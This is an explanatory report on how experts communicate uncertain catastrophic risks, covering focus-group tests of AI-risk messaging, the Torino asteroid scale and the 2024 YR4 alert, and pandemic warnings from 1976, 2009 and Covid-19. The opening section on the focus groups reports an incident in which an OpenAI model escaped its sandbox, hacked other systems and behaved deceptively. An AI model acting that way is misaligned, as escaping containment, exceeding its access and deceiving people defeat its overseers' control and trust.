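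Engagious, a focus-group firm, ran the most recent test of how to lead an audience from familiar harms to catastrophic ones. In July and August 2026, it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. In *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing a recent incident, then future catastrophes, and finally specific regulations.

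In the first round, the script supported its warning of catastrophe by quoting the concerns of AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it), then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed future risks as scaremongering.

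The incident may well have caused the change, but Engagious altered other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanising. The firm reports no sample size or control group. It also began with the idea of moving from present to future harms and does not report testing any other order, so the results can't show that this order works best.

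Because a single incident can persuade people, describing one is both useful and risky for a panel. An AI system escaping its sandbox is evidence that developers can lose control of such a system, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will cause human extinction. A horrified listener may not distinguish between the two claims. A panel that describes such an incident should say how much it changed the panel's estimate, even if the change was very small.

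In the first round, participants also supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a requirement to report incidents, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If this holds more widely, campaigners may not need to frighten people to win support for regulation.

### Fatalism about AI

As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured directly whether warnings about AI make people fatalistic, but surveys have measured related attitudes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) measured how likely a Harvard audience thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority they gave to preventing it. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports on a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans, most of whom disagreed with statements such as "I worry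 that AI will take over the world". Worry is a poor measure of fatalism, because people who worry may still believe that regulation will work, and people may be calm because they have given up.

The closest evidence concerns general beliefs about the end of the world. Matthew Billet and colleagues asked people about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. The University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action. Those who believed divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people can tolerate distressing threats if they believe their actions matter and that a utopia will follow.

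This pattern fits Witte's model, since people who blame human actions can also imagine humans acting differently. But the study compared people who already held different beliefs, so it can't show that a warning would change anyone's sense of control. People convinced that the end is near are also not typical of the audience for a panel that puts the chance of catastrophe at 3%.

An experiment could test fatalism about AI directly by giving everyone the same estimate of the risk but telling only some of them what governments and companies could do about it. Participants would then say whether they think anyone could prevent the catastrophe and whether they would support the effort. They should also estimate how likely it is, because a message that reduces fatalism could also lead people to underestimate the risk. In Sandman's example, hearing about emergency plans made a factory's neighbours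 think an accident was less likely.

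## Asteroid warnings: publishing a probability that keeps changing

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a single message, or a message and one correction. Astronomers who track asteroids, however, recalculate the chance of an impact whenever new observations arrive, and they post each figure online. In early 2025 the posted estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 rose from a fraction of a percent to 3.1% and then fell sharply.

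### The Torino Scale

As searches improved in the 1990s, astronomers found more asteroids that they could not immediately rule out as threats. They debated whether to keep possible collisions secret, according to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, and a working group of the International Astronomical Union firmly supported openness. In 1999, at a meeting in Torino, Italy, the group adopted a scale from 0 to 10 for explaining such discoveries to the public. Wilkins (2025) reports in New Scientist that the scale's creator, Richard Binzel of MIT, still describes public communication about asteroids as a moral responsibility.

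The scale combines the chance of a collision with the energy it would release. According to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*, an asteroid the size of a basketball court could release as much energy as a one-megaton nuclear bomb. One a kilometre wide would release tens of thousands of times more. The table condenses the wording on NASA's website.

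| Level | Zone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
| 1 | Green | Routine discovery, collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Somewhat close pass, collision very unlikely |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of local destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of regional devastation |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation |
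| 6–7 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Red | Certain collision with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) effects |

The Torino level does not depend on how soon the collision might happen. Binzel's 2000 paper, *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, therefore recommended always reporting the level with the date. The current descriptions of the levels do take timing into account. At levels 3 and 4, the public and officials should pay attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away.

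An asteroid that could cause local destruction is at level 3 of the scale from a 1% chance of impact until impact is certain. One with a 60% chance of destroying a city would therefore still be at level 3. According to that level's description, new observations will most likely move the asteroid down to level 0, which would be wrong in this case.

The original Torino scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". Binzel conceded that the scale had frightened people, the opposite of what he intended. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's asteroid programme, also worried about credibility. He told Adler (*Impact risk scale revised*, 2005) that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day.

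In 2005 astronomers announced new descriptions for the levels of the asteroid danger scale, without changing the calculations. Levels 2 to 4 now merit "attention by astronomers", and the descriptions include the useful information that further tracking will probably remove the threat, which prepares readers for the number to fall. Replacing the word "concern" is harder to defend as a correction because, as Fischhoff argues, how concerned to be about a 1% chance of losing a city depends partly on values. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming*, also made the attempt to calm people part of the news.

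Critics quoted in *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* thought asteroid risks were too complex and variable for simple numbers and colours. Brian Marsden of the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics objected that the scale ignored how little astronomers knew about a newly found asteroid's orbit. He proposed a "Purgatorio Ratio", which divided the time they had tracked an asteroid by the time left until the first possible impact, and suggested ignoring the threat if the result was below 0.01.

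Marsden was reacting to the asteroid now called Apophis, which is more than 300 metres wide. In December 2004 its chance of hitting Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%, and it rose to level 4, still the highest for any asteroid. The alert lasted only a few days. Astronomers then found archived images taken three months before the asteroid's discovery, which ruled out the 2029 impact (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Under the revised wording, Apophis would not have merited public attention even at its peak, because the possible impact was more than 24 years away.

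### From 0.05% to 3.1% and back

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. The asteroid was already fading, and astronomers expected to lose sight of it in spring 2025 and not see it again until 2028. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office, gives the fullest account of what followed. The probabilities below are NASA's unless marked otherwise. NEODyS is a private group in Italy that also calculates impact risks.

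| Date | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% | NASA, ESA and NEODyS systems flag a possible impact |
| 31 December | Below 1% | NASA's orbit analysts alert its planetary defence office |
| 22 January 2025 | About 0.5% (ESA 0.99%) | The office warns NASA's head of planetary science |
| 27 January | Just over 1% | All three groups raise the asteroid to level 3 |
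| 28 January | 1.2% | The office notifies NASA's leaders, the White House, the State Department, the Space Force and the disaster agency FEMA |
| 29–30 January | 1.3% | Astronomers notify the UN, which notifies its member states |
| 18 February | 3.1% (ESA 2.8%, NEODyS 2.3%) | The probability peaks |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halve the figure |
| 20 February | 0.28% | The asteroid is no longer above the 1% threshold |
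| 24 February | 0.004% | NASA and the warning network send closing notices |

The formal notices went out when the probability of impact passed 1%. A NASA directive covers notices within the US government. Under a separate agreement, the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, must warn of any object over ten metres wide with more than a 1% chance of impact. The network had never before sent the UN such a warning outside an exercise. It also notified the group of space agencies that would recommend a mission to deflect an asteroid. On 5 February that group decided it was too early to recommend one.

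The public could already see the estimates online before these notices were issued. Applying Marsden's ratio would have kept the asteroid out of the news for about four weeks, until the ratio passed 0.01 around 25 January. By then astronomers had tracked the asteroid for 29 days, and about 2,890 days remained before the possible impact. The probability of impact passed 1% two days later.

NASA calculated the record 3.1% probability after a full moon had stopped observations for about a week, adding one new position measurement from each of two telescopes. That evening, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told the planetary defence office that newer data would lower the probability to 2.5%.

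### Why the number rises before it falls

Telescope observations leave a range of orbits that all fit the data. These orbits put 2024 YR4 at different points along a long, thin strip of space on 22 December 2032, and Earth lay inside the strip. If every point on the strip is equally likely,

chance of impact = width of Earth / length of strip

If an asteroid's possible positions form a strip 100 Earth widths long, and Earth is inside it, the chance of impact is 1%. New observations shorten the strip. If it shrinks to 33 Earth widths, about 420,000 km, and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3%. It rises because astronomers have ruled out two-thirds of the possible positions, all of them misses, and not because the asteroid has changed course.

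The chance of impact is zero once the strip no longer includes Earth. If Earth stays inside, the chance rises to 10% when the strip is ten Earth widths long and approaches certainty as it shrinks to one Earth width. In reality, positions near the middle of the strip are more likely than those at its ends, so the probability falls in steps as Earth moves towards the edge. This is why NASA's figure fell to 1.5% and then 0.28% before nearly reaching zero.

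A rise in the impact probability is no reason to expect another, though someone who saw 1.3% become 2.3% and then 3.1% could easily think a collision was getting closer. When the strip that the asteroid might pass through shrinks from 100 Earth widths to 33, Earth has a one-in-three chance of being in the part that remains. A probability that starts at 1% should therefore reach 3% one time in three and drop to zero the other two times, which still averages 1%.

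By the same logic, if astronomers expect their figure to be higher on average after the next observations, they should raise it now. In mid-January, Farnocchia's simulations gave a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%, which implies that the chance of impact was already at least 0.7%. NASA's published figure on 21 January was 0.55%. ESA and NEODyS soon had 0.99% and 0.89%, so NASA's may have been slightly low.

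A calibrated 3% ends at zero 97 times in 100, so the fall in February was not a correction of a mistake. A fair test of whether astronomers exaggerate would count every asteroid whose probability ever reached 3%, including any that went higher. Counting only those that peaked at 3% would leave out any asteroid that hit Earth, because its probability would have kept rising to 100%.

Nobody will soon be able to test whether asteroids given a 1% chance of impact hit about 1% of the time. In *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, his slides for a 4 February meeting of the warning network, Farnocchia estimated that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits Earth about once in 5,000 years. If one in 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance goes on to hit, such alerts should come about once in 50 years.

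The slides also forecast how the probability might change. It would probably drop below 0.1% before the asteroid faded from view, but in the worst simulated case it would exceed 20%. Borzych found that such forecasts helped NASA's planetary defence office advise the agency's leaders. But in its public posts from February, collected under *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, NASA wrote that further observations might rule out an impact or raise its probability, without saying which was more likely. If NASA had published the forecast, a rise to 3% would have looked much less like a trend.

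ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) included a video explaining why impact probabilities often rise and then fall. Toshi Hirabayashi, who works on planetary defence, still thought the probability alone had not helped the public enough. In Georgia Tech's *How Do Scientists Calculate the Probability That an Asteroid Could Hit Earth?*, he suggests waiting for more data or developing new measures of risk. Waiting would be hard to reconcile with publishing the data automatically, and it could look like concealment if someone else calculated the probability first.

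### NASA's review of its own warning

In March 2025 the planetary defence office asked Todd Borzych, an Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review the episode. He interviewed 36 specialists and officials and drew on about 900 emails and 70 major articles. He judged the public messaging "generally a public relations success" because NASA and ESA had released accurate information openly.

There is a good case for that verdict. Most of the coverage Borzych examined correctly described the chance of impact as small but not zero. ESA advised its partners to avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss, much as the Cambridge group recommends. When the probability fell sharply, Michigan Public's *The odds of a 'city-killer' asteroid hitting Earth have fallen to zero* (2025) opened by noting that astronomers had called this the most likely outcome.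 At least some journalists had therefore understood that the lower figure did not retract the earlier warning.

But the office that ran the warning also commissioned the review, and many of the people Borzych interviewed had taken part in the response. NASA had consulted citizens about asteroids at two forums in 2014, but his list of contributors includes no members of the public or journalists. His main finding from the 70 articles is that NASA, ESA and their orbit analysts received plenty of credit, which is little evidence of what readers understood.

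Borzych found that NASA's planetary defence office needed approval from further up the agency before posting information online, even when the underlying data were already public. ESA published more detail sooner, and a few news outlets mistakenly thought NASA was not involved. NASA's orbit analysts suggested approving basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and the estimated size, so that a web page could show them immediately.

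NASA also chose not to publish a map of possible impact sites. Its planetary defence office thought a map would mislead people by leaving out the much larger region of space in which the asteroid would miss. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map anyway. A newspaper then redrew it, wrongly adding several countries, and some smaller papers repeated the error. An official map marked with the chance of a miss might have been harder to distort, though newspapers could have redrawn that too.

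Without a map, people who read "3.1%" also could not tell whether the risk applied to them. The possible impact sites ran across parts of South America, central Africa and South Asia, and included Lagos and Mumbai. None were in the United States, so Americans had no reason to fear a direct hit on their homes.

Borzych says a unified narrative reduced confusion and delayed information by a few days at most. Some people inside the effort complained that their organisations had lost credit because of the need to "control the narrative". Although a unified narrative can hide disagreement, the agencies hid little of theirs. Their published estimates ranged from 2.3% to 3.1% at the peak, and there is no sign that the difference damaged trust.

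Their earlier agreement on timing is more questionable. According to Farnocchia's slides, the three groups decided on 23 January to accept small differences but to cross 1% at the same time. ESA had already calculated 0.99%. The groups used the delay to compare how they weighted observations, which was sensible because crossing 1% would trigger notices to governments. But this rule can hold back the warning until the lowest estimate reaches 1%.

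The most serious omission concerned whether 2024 YR4 could be stopped if it were on a collision course. After the danger had passed, Patrick Michel, who leads the science on an ESA mission that studies asteroid deflection, said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* that stopping it would have been possible but would have left no room for error. This was "something we didn't really say to the public", he said, because experts were fairly sure the risk would go away.

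Simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggest that a single spacecraft could deflect a 90-metre asteroid, but the small push would need ten years to build up into a miss. In February 2025, the possible impact in 2032 was less than eight years away. A smaller asteroid would have been easier to deal with, but astronomers knew only that the one approaching was between 40 and 90 metres wide. If it had faded from view while the risk was still substantial, governments might have had to start building a mission before knowing whether they needed it.

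Michel's reason is understandable, since discussing failed deflections could have made a collision sound likely. But being confident that an asteroid will miss is different from being able to stop it. NASA could have explained that a miss was by far the most likely outcome and that deflection would be difficult if the risk remained. Borzych's review lists a New York Post story from 19 February about how NASA might destroy the asteroid, so people were reading about deflection anyway, and silence about its difficulty could have falsely reassured them.

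No published survey appears to have asked people what they believed about 2024 YR4 while the probability was changing. Posts from NASA's asteroid account on X each received hundreds of thousands of views, but view counts don't show whether people understood the posts. In February 2025 Scientific American described an "increasingly befuddled public" who wondered why astronomers seemed calm as the odds rose. Hirabayashi's students and colleagues also had questions, and news organisations kept asking NASA why the number changed. These accounts suggest that the changes confused people more than the 3% figure itself did, but they come from people who cared enough to ask, so they don't show how many others panicked, ignored the warning or thought NASA had made a mistake.

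### The Moon and later alerts

As the chance of hitting Earth fell, the chance of hitting the Moon rose, because the shrinking strip of possible positions still included the Moon. NASA put the probability of a lunar impact at 0.8% on 19 February 2025, 1.7% on 24 February and 4.3% in June, when the asteroid was already too faint for further observations. The warning network had no mandate to monitor lunar impacts, although some researchers thought debris from one could be a hazard near Earth.

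The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. The agency explained that the new prediction reflected greater precision, not a change in the asteroid's course. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the new data cut the uncertainty in the asteroid's position at the 2032 encounter from 23,000 km to 720 km.

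A probability can remain in the news for months after astronomers have withdrawn it. In mid-September 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) estimated that the asteroid is about 61 metres wide and confirmed that it cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century. Two weeks later, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 still ran the headline *Earth is in the clear, but 'city killer' asteroid could still hit the moon*.

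In mid-2026 NASA was still using the Torino Scale's revised wording from 2005, but the speed at which astronomers alert one another has changed. Lance Benner, a radar specialist, told Borzych that the Goldstone radar in California could probably have detected 2024 YR4 if its operators had heard about it by 28 December 2024. The measurement might have kept the asteroid from reaching even level 1. But nobody yet knew that the asteroid mattered, and the operators were away for the holidays. The more powerful Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the level 3 alert.

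Faster alerts to astronomers could therefore mean fewer public alarms. In April 2025 the warning network tested automatic alerts and a shared message channel on another asteroid, 2025 FA22, which fell back to level 0 within days. In *2024 YR4*, Deen and Lam (2026) put that asteroid's initial chance of impact at 1 in 8,300.

By January 2026, observers were promptly following up each object added to ESA's risk list, according to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026*. None of the objects added in 2025 still had a rating above −3 on the technical Palermo Scale, which compares an asteroid's risk with the background risk of impacts. A rating of −3 means a thousandth of the background risk, and −6 means a millionth. ESA's *Newsletter May 2026* describes two newly discovered asteroids whose ratings came close to −3, then dropped below −6 after further observations.

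Even with faster follow-up, astronomers will have many more discoveries to check. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope, due to launch no earlier than September 2027, should together find about ten times as many near-Earth asteroids as current searches. Asteroids have been reaching level 1 two or three times a year. Experts who spoke to Borzych predicted anywhere from several a year to one a month in the future. Their estimates vary partly because the new telescopes may also rule out threats sooner.

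## Pandemic warnings: the cost of false alarms and false reassurance

Astronomers withdrew their warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4 within a week of its peak because new observations settled the question. Infectious disease specialists may need months to learn whether an outbreak will become a severe pandemic, and by then it can be too late to make a vaccine or slow the spread. Governments have to act while their advisers are still unsure, and the public later judges the advice by what happened.

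### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 a flu virus normally found in pigs spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It killed one man and may have infected as many as 500. Specialists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. But investigators found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

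*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, describes how the committee that advised the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines agreed on 10 March 1976 that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Nobody asked for these figures at the meeting, and the members revealed them only when Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed them afterwards.

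The warning grew stronger as it moved up through the government.

| Date in 1976 | Who | How likely an epidemic was |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | A chance of 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | CDC director David Sencer, in a memo to his superiors | "A strong possibility" |
| 15 March | Health secretary David Mathews, in a note to the budget director | Evidence that there "will be" a major epidemic, projected to kill a million Americans |
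| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the press | "A very real possibility", of unknown severity |

Ford was more careful in public than Mathews had been in private, but he also announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

Part of the exaggeration came from merging the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Neustadt and Fineberg think some members may have had the same low figure in mind for each. If the chance of spread and the chance that a spreading virus would be that deadly were both 2%, the chance of another 1918 was 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If both were 20%, it was 1 in 25.

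When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. Mathews later explained that "unknown" had to mean more than zero. He thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to act on. The official meant to be cautious by withholding a number, but this made the most drastic response easier to justify.

Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to give a number for the probability of a pandemic, according to the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*. Many doctors thought it unprofessional to quantify a personal judgement, especially in front of laymen. But without a number, nobody could say whether the danger was shrinking. By the summer there was no further sign of swine flu, yet Cooper still told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so Ford had no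 grounds for changing course.

One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the committee switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to storing the vaccine. He got no answer. Neustadt and Fineberg consider his question the best substitute for a probability when experts won't give one. Answering it would also have separated the urgent decision to make vaccine from the decision to inject it, which could have waited for a second outbreak.

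Before his announcement, Ford asked a room of invited scientists whether anyone objected. Nobody spoke, though one later regretted staying silent. That evening CBS News, whose sources included experts inside the CDC, reported that some doctors and public health officials thought the programme premature but were afraid to say so publicly. Experts had appeared unanimous for only a few hours, which supports the case for publishing dissent at the start.

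The pandemic never came. Officials vaccinated about 40 million people before suspending the programme in December because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome. In his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book, Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, describes the syndrome as often paralysing and sometimes fatal. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death per two million people vaccinated, or roughly 20 deaths. Califano replaced Sencer soon after taking office.

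A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed a new prevention programme. Their evidence comes from interviews, so it is a better guide to the agency's standing in Washington than to public opinion. They blame the damage largely on overselling, and believe the CDC would have kept more credibility if Sencer had spelled out the uncertainties.

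### The mild pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 laboratories confirmed human cases of a new H1N1 flu virus (swine flu) in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) announced the outbreak on 24 April and raised its alert level twice within a week, according to the official review of the UK response, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010). On 11 June WHO declared a pandemic. Its alert levels measured how widely a virus was spreading, so a mild virus could reach the top level. Many people did not know this, and until early May a page on WHO's website described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

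When the virus turned out to be milder than feared, some politicians suspected corruption. Inside Story reports that Wolfgang Wodarg, who chaired the Council of Europe's health committee, told a hearing that the world had spent about $18 billion and vaccinated millions "for no good reason". He alleged that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic, to the benefit of drug companies.

Fineberg, by then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired an international committee that reviewed WHO's conduct and reported in 2011. The committee found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret during the pandemic. It also warned that the world was still ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, which was easy to ignore because the last one had been mild.

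British officials had the different problem of how to publish a reasonable worst case, which is a severe but plausible scenario for planning, not a forecast. A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) shows how officials built the one for pandemic flu. In a population of about 60 million, up to 50% (30 million people) might have symptoms. Of those, up to 4% (1.2 million) might need hospital care, a quarter of them in critical care, and up to 2.5% (750,000) might die. The document calls it "relatively unlikely" that high rates of illness and death would occur together, and its figures leave out the effects of any government response.

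In July 2009 the UK government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu. It cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October. The virus killed 457 people in the UK. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the 65,000 figure "far too pessimistic".

Critics who say this are treating the worst case as a forecast. If planners choose a scenario with a 1% chance of being exceeded, the actual toll should be lower 99 times in 100. But 65,000 is about 140 times the actual toll, and because the government had not said how likely that scenario was, nobody could tell whether the officials had been prudent or had badly misjudged the virus.

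They also had poor data. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* notes that estimating how deadly a virus is requires blood tests to show how many people have caught it, including those with few or no symptoms. The results came only in September 2009, after the first wave. The article adds that the pandemic was less mild than many people came to believe.

Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the UK review. Her team read 700 documents and she conducted 100 interviews, according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for future planning*. She judged the response, which cost £1.2 billion, "proportionate and effective". Williams (2010) reports that more than half of the money went on preparations such as vaccine contracts and stockpiles of antiviral drugs. Hine wanted the government's chief scientific adviser to convene a group to review how officials calculated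 scenarios like the one with 750,000 deaths, but she did not propose a different figure. She said ministers had to decide whether to pay for coping with the full worst case.

*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Switzerland* (2012), by Adrian Bangerter and colleagues, surveyed the same 602 people in spring 2009 and a year later, and found that trust had fallen in almost every institution it asked about. Many respondents were also worried about the vaccine's side effects, so the drop may not have been a reaction to the false alarm itself.

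### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Severe pandemics are too rare for anyone to study how people respond to repeated warnings about them. Most research on the "cry wolf" effect concerns storms, which lead to many warnings and false alarms.

In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996. Officials in South Carolina had told people to evacuate both times, and both storms came ashore further north. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people left for the second storm. Residents relied more on their own assessment of the danger, which drew on other sources as well as official advice.

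Tornado research is less reassuring. Roughly three-quarters of US tornado warnings have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared local false alarm rates with tornado deaths and injuries. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed, but the result is hard to dismiss because it concerns deaths rather than stated intentions.

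Joseph Trainor and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015). People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced bore little relation to the official record. People disagree, for example, about whether a warning was false if a tornado touched down in the next county.

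*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) is the most useful of these studies for an expert panel. Participants used advice from a forecasting system to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice less when the system produced more false alarms, but reducing false alarms helped only slightly. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and trust more than reducing false alarms did. Someone told there is a 30% chance of ice has less reason to feel deceived when the road stays clear than someone told only to spread salt.

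Sandman's claim that people forgive false alarms is therefore fairly well supported for a single warning that gives the odds, but less so for frequent warnings without them. Pandemic warnings are rare, which should help panels. But a national vaccination programme requires far more of people than sheltering from a storm for an hour, and none of these studies tested a warning that led people to accept a medical risk.

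### Covid-19 and the word "low"

On 24 January 2020 Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said in *CMO for England statement on the Wuhan novel coronavirus* that "the risk to the UK public remains low". He added that there might well be cases and that the country was well prepared. Six days later the UK's four chief medical officers raised the risk from low to moderate, but said they did not think the risk to individuals had changed, according to the Health Foundation's *UK CMOs raise risk of novel coronavirus to public* (2020). In mid-February the University of Wolverhampton's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) still repeated the official message that the risk was moderate for the public and low for individuals.

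A student could hardly have made sense of the distinction between risk to the public and risk to individuals, since the public consists of individuals. The officials apparently meant that the government should prepare for an epidemic, although a given person was unlikely to catch the virus at that point. Both can be true, but if there was a 10% chance of an epidemic that would infect 80% of the population, each person would have had about an 8% chance of eventually catching the virus, even if almost nobody in the country had it yet.

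American officials used similar wording. On 17 January Nancy Messonnier of the CDC said the current risk to the public was low and described transmission between people as "limited". BuzzFeed News later reported that the CDC's information had been wrong. Within days CDC officials knew that the virus was spreading between people in Asia. Messonnier said this raised their concern, but they still called the risk low. CIDRAP reported that health secretary Alex Azar then spoke of a potentially very serious public health threat and told Americans not to worry for their own safety. On 25 February he again said the immediate risk was low, but warned that this could "change quickly", according to a transcript from Rev (2020). The same day Messonnier told reporters that disruption to everyday life might be severe.

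Some advisers were more worried than these announcements suggest. England's deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, was "seriously concerned" in January, more than two months before the UK's first lockdown (Lott-Lavigna, 2023, *Jonathan Van-Tam was 'seriously concerned' by Covid threat in January 2020*). In the first half of February, planners were working with a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus. *COVID*, an article on the UK's preparedness, reports that they expected half of those infected to have symptoms. That is up to 40% of the population, slightly less than in the old flu scenario.

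Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on these decisions in *Module 2 Report* in November 2025. She summarised the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". She says all four UK governments knew about the 80% scenario but relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. Ministers were therefore falsely reassured about their own plans as well as about the virus.

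An earlier worst case had contributed to that reassurance. The UK's 2017 public risk register included a scenario for new infectious diseases other than flu, with several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. This was far too mild, although critics usually fault reasonable worst cases for being too frightening. The Inquiry's first report, in 2024, recommended that planners stop relying on single worst cases and consider a wider range of scenarios.

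Hallett also cites evidence that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that this figure came from modelling at Imperial College London, and that the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculation as fact. The figure depends on how people would have behaved under an earlier lockdown, so it is less certain than a count of deaths. The objection does not affect Hallett's finding that governments had clear warning signs and responded slowly.

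### Worst cases mistaken for forecasts

Hallett's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), examines how the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the UK's main panel during the pandemic, presented its advice. SAGE's minutes gave a single consensus view, a practice dating from Hine's 2010 recommendation that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". They left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated confidence. Hallett reports that Whitty now thinks SAGE should have distinguished high from low confidence more consistently from the start.

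Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, told the Inquiry that expressing a single view steers ministers towards a particular policy. Van-Tam defended the practice, saying that a prime minister who heard several conflicting opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up following one person. Hallett concluded that consensus had worked on balance and had delayed advice by two days at most. She wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and explain what causes any uncertainty.

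SAGE could also be too cautious about which measures it considered. John Edmunds, a modeller, said his group had been slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. A panel that guesses what ministers will tolerate can leave them unaware of an option, and neither a consensus statement nor a confidence rating would show that the option was missing.

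In autumn 2020 modellers drafted new "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which described the worst that could realistically happen if the government did nothing more. But at the end of October the government used them in public to justify a second lockdown. When deaths stayed below the scenarios, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for making bad predictions. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, recalled being among those portrayed as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

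The lower death toll could not show whether the scenarios were right, because the government had introduced countermeasures that the modellers had assumed would be absent. To test the scenarios, researchers would need another model to estimate how many deaths the lockdown prevented. When people act on a warning and prevent deaths, the warning can therefore look like a false alarm. Panels can reduce this confusion by publishing a figure for what they expect with the planned measures alongside one for what could happen without them.

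Hallett reports that scientists received abuse and threats during the pandemic. She also says that ministers' repeated claim to be "following the science" gave the false impression that SAGE was making the decisions. In March 2026 the UK government responded to her report, and listed among the period's failures unclear public messaging and the failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy.

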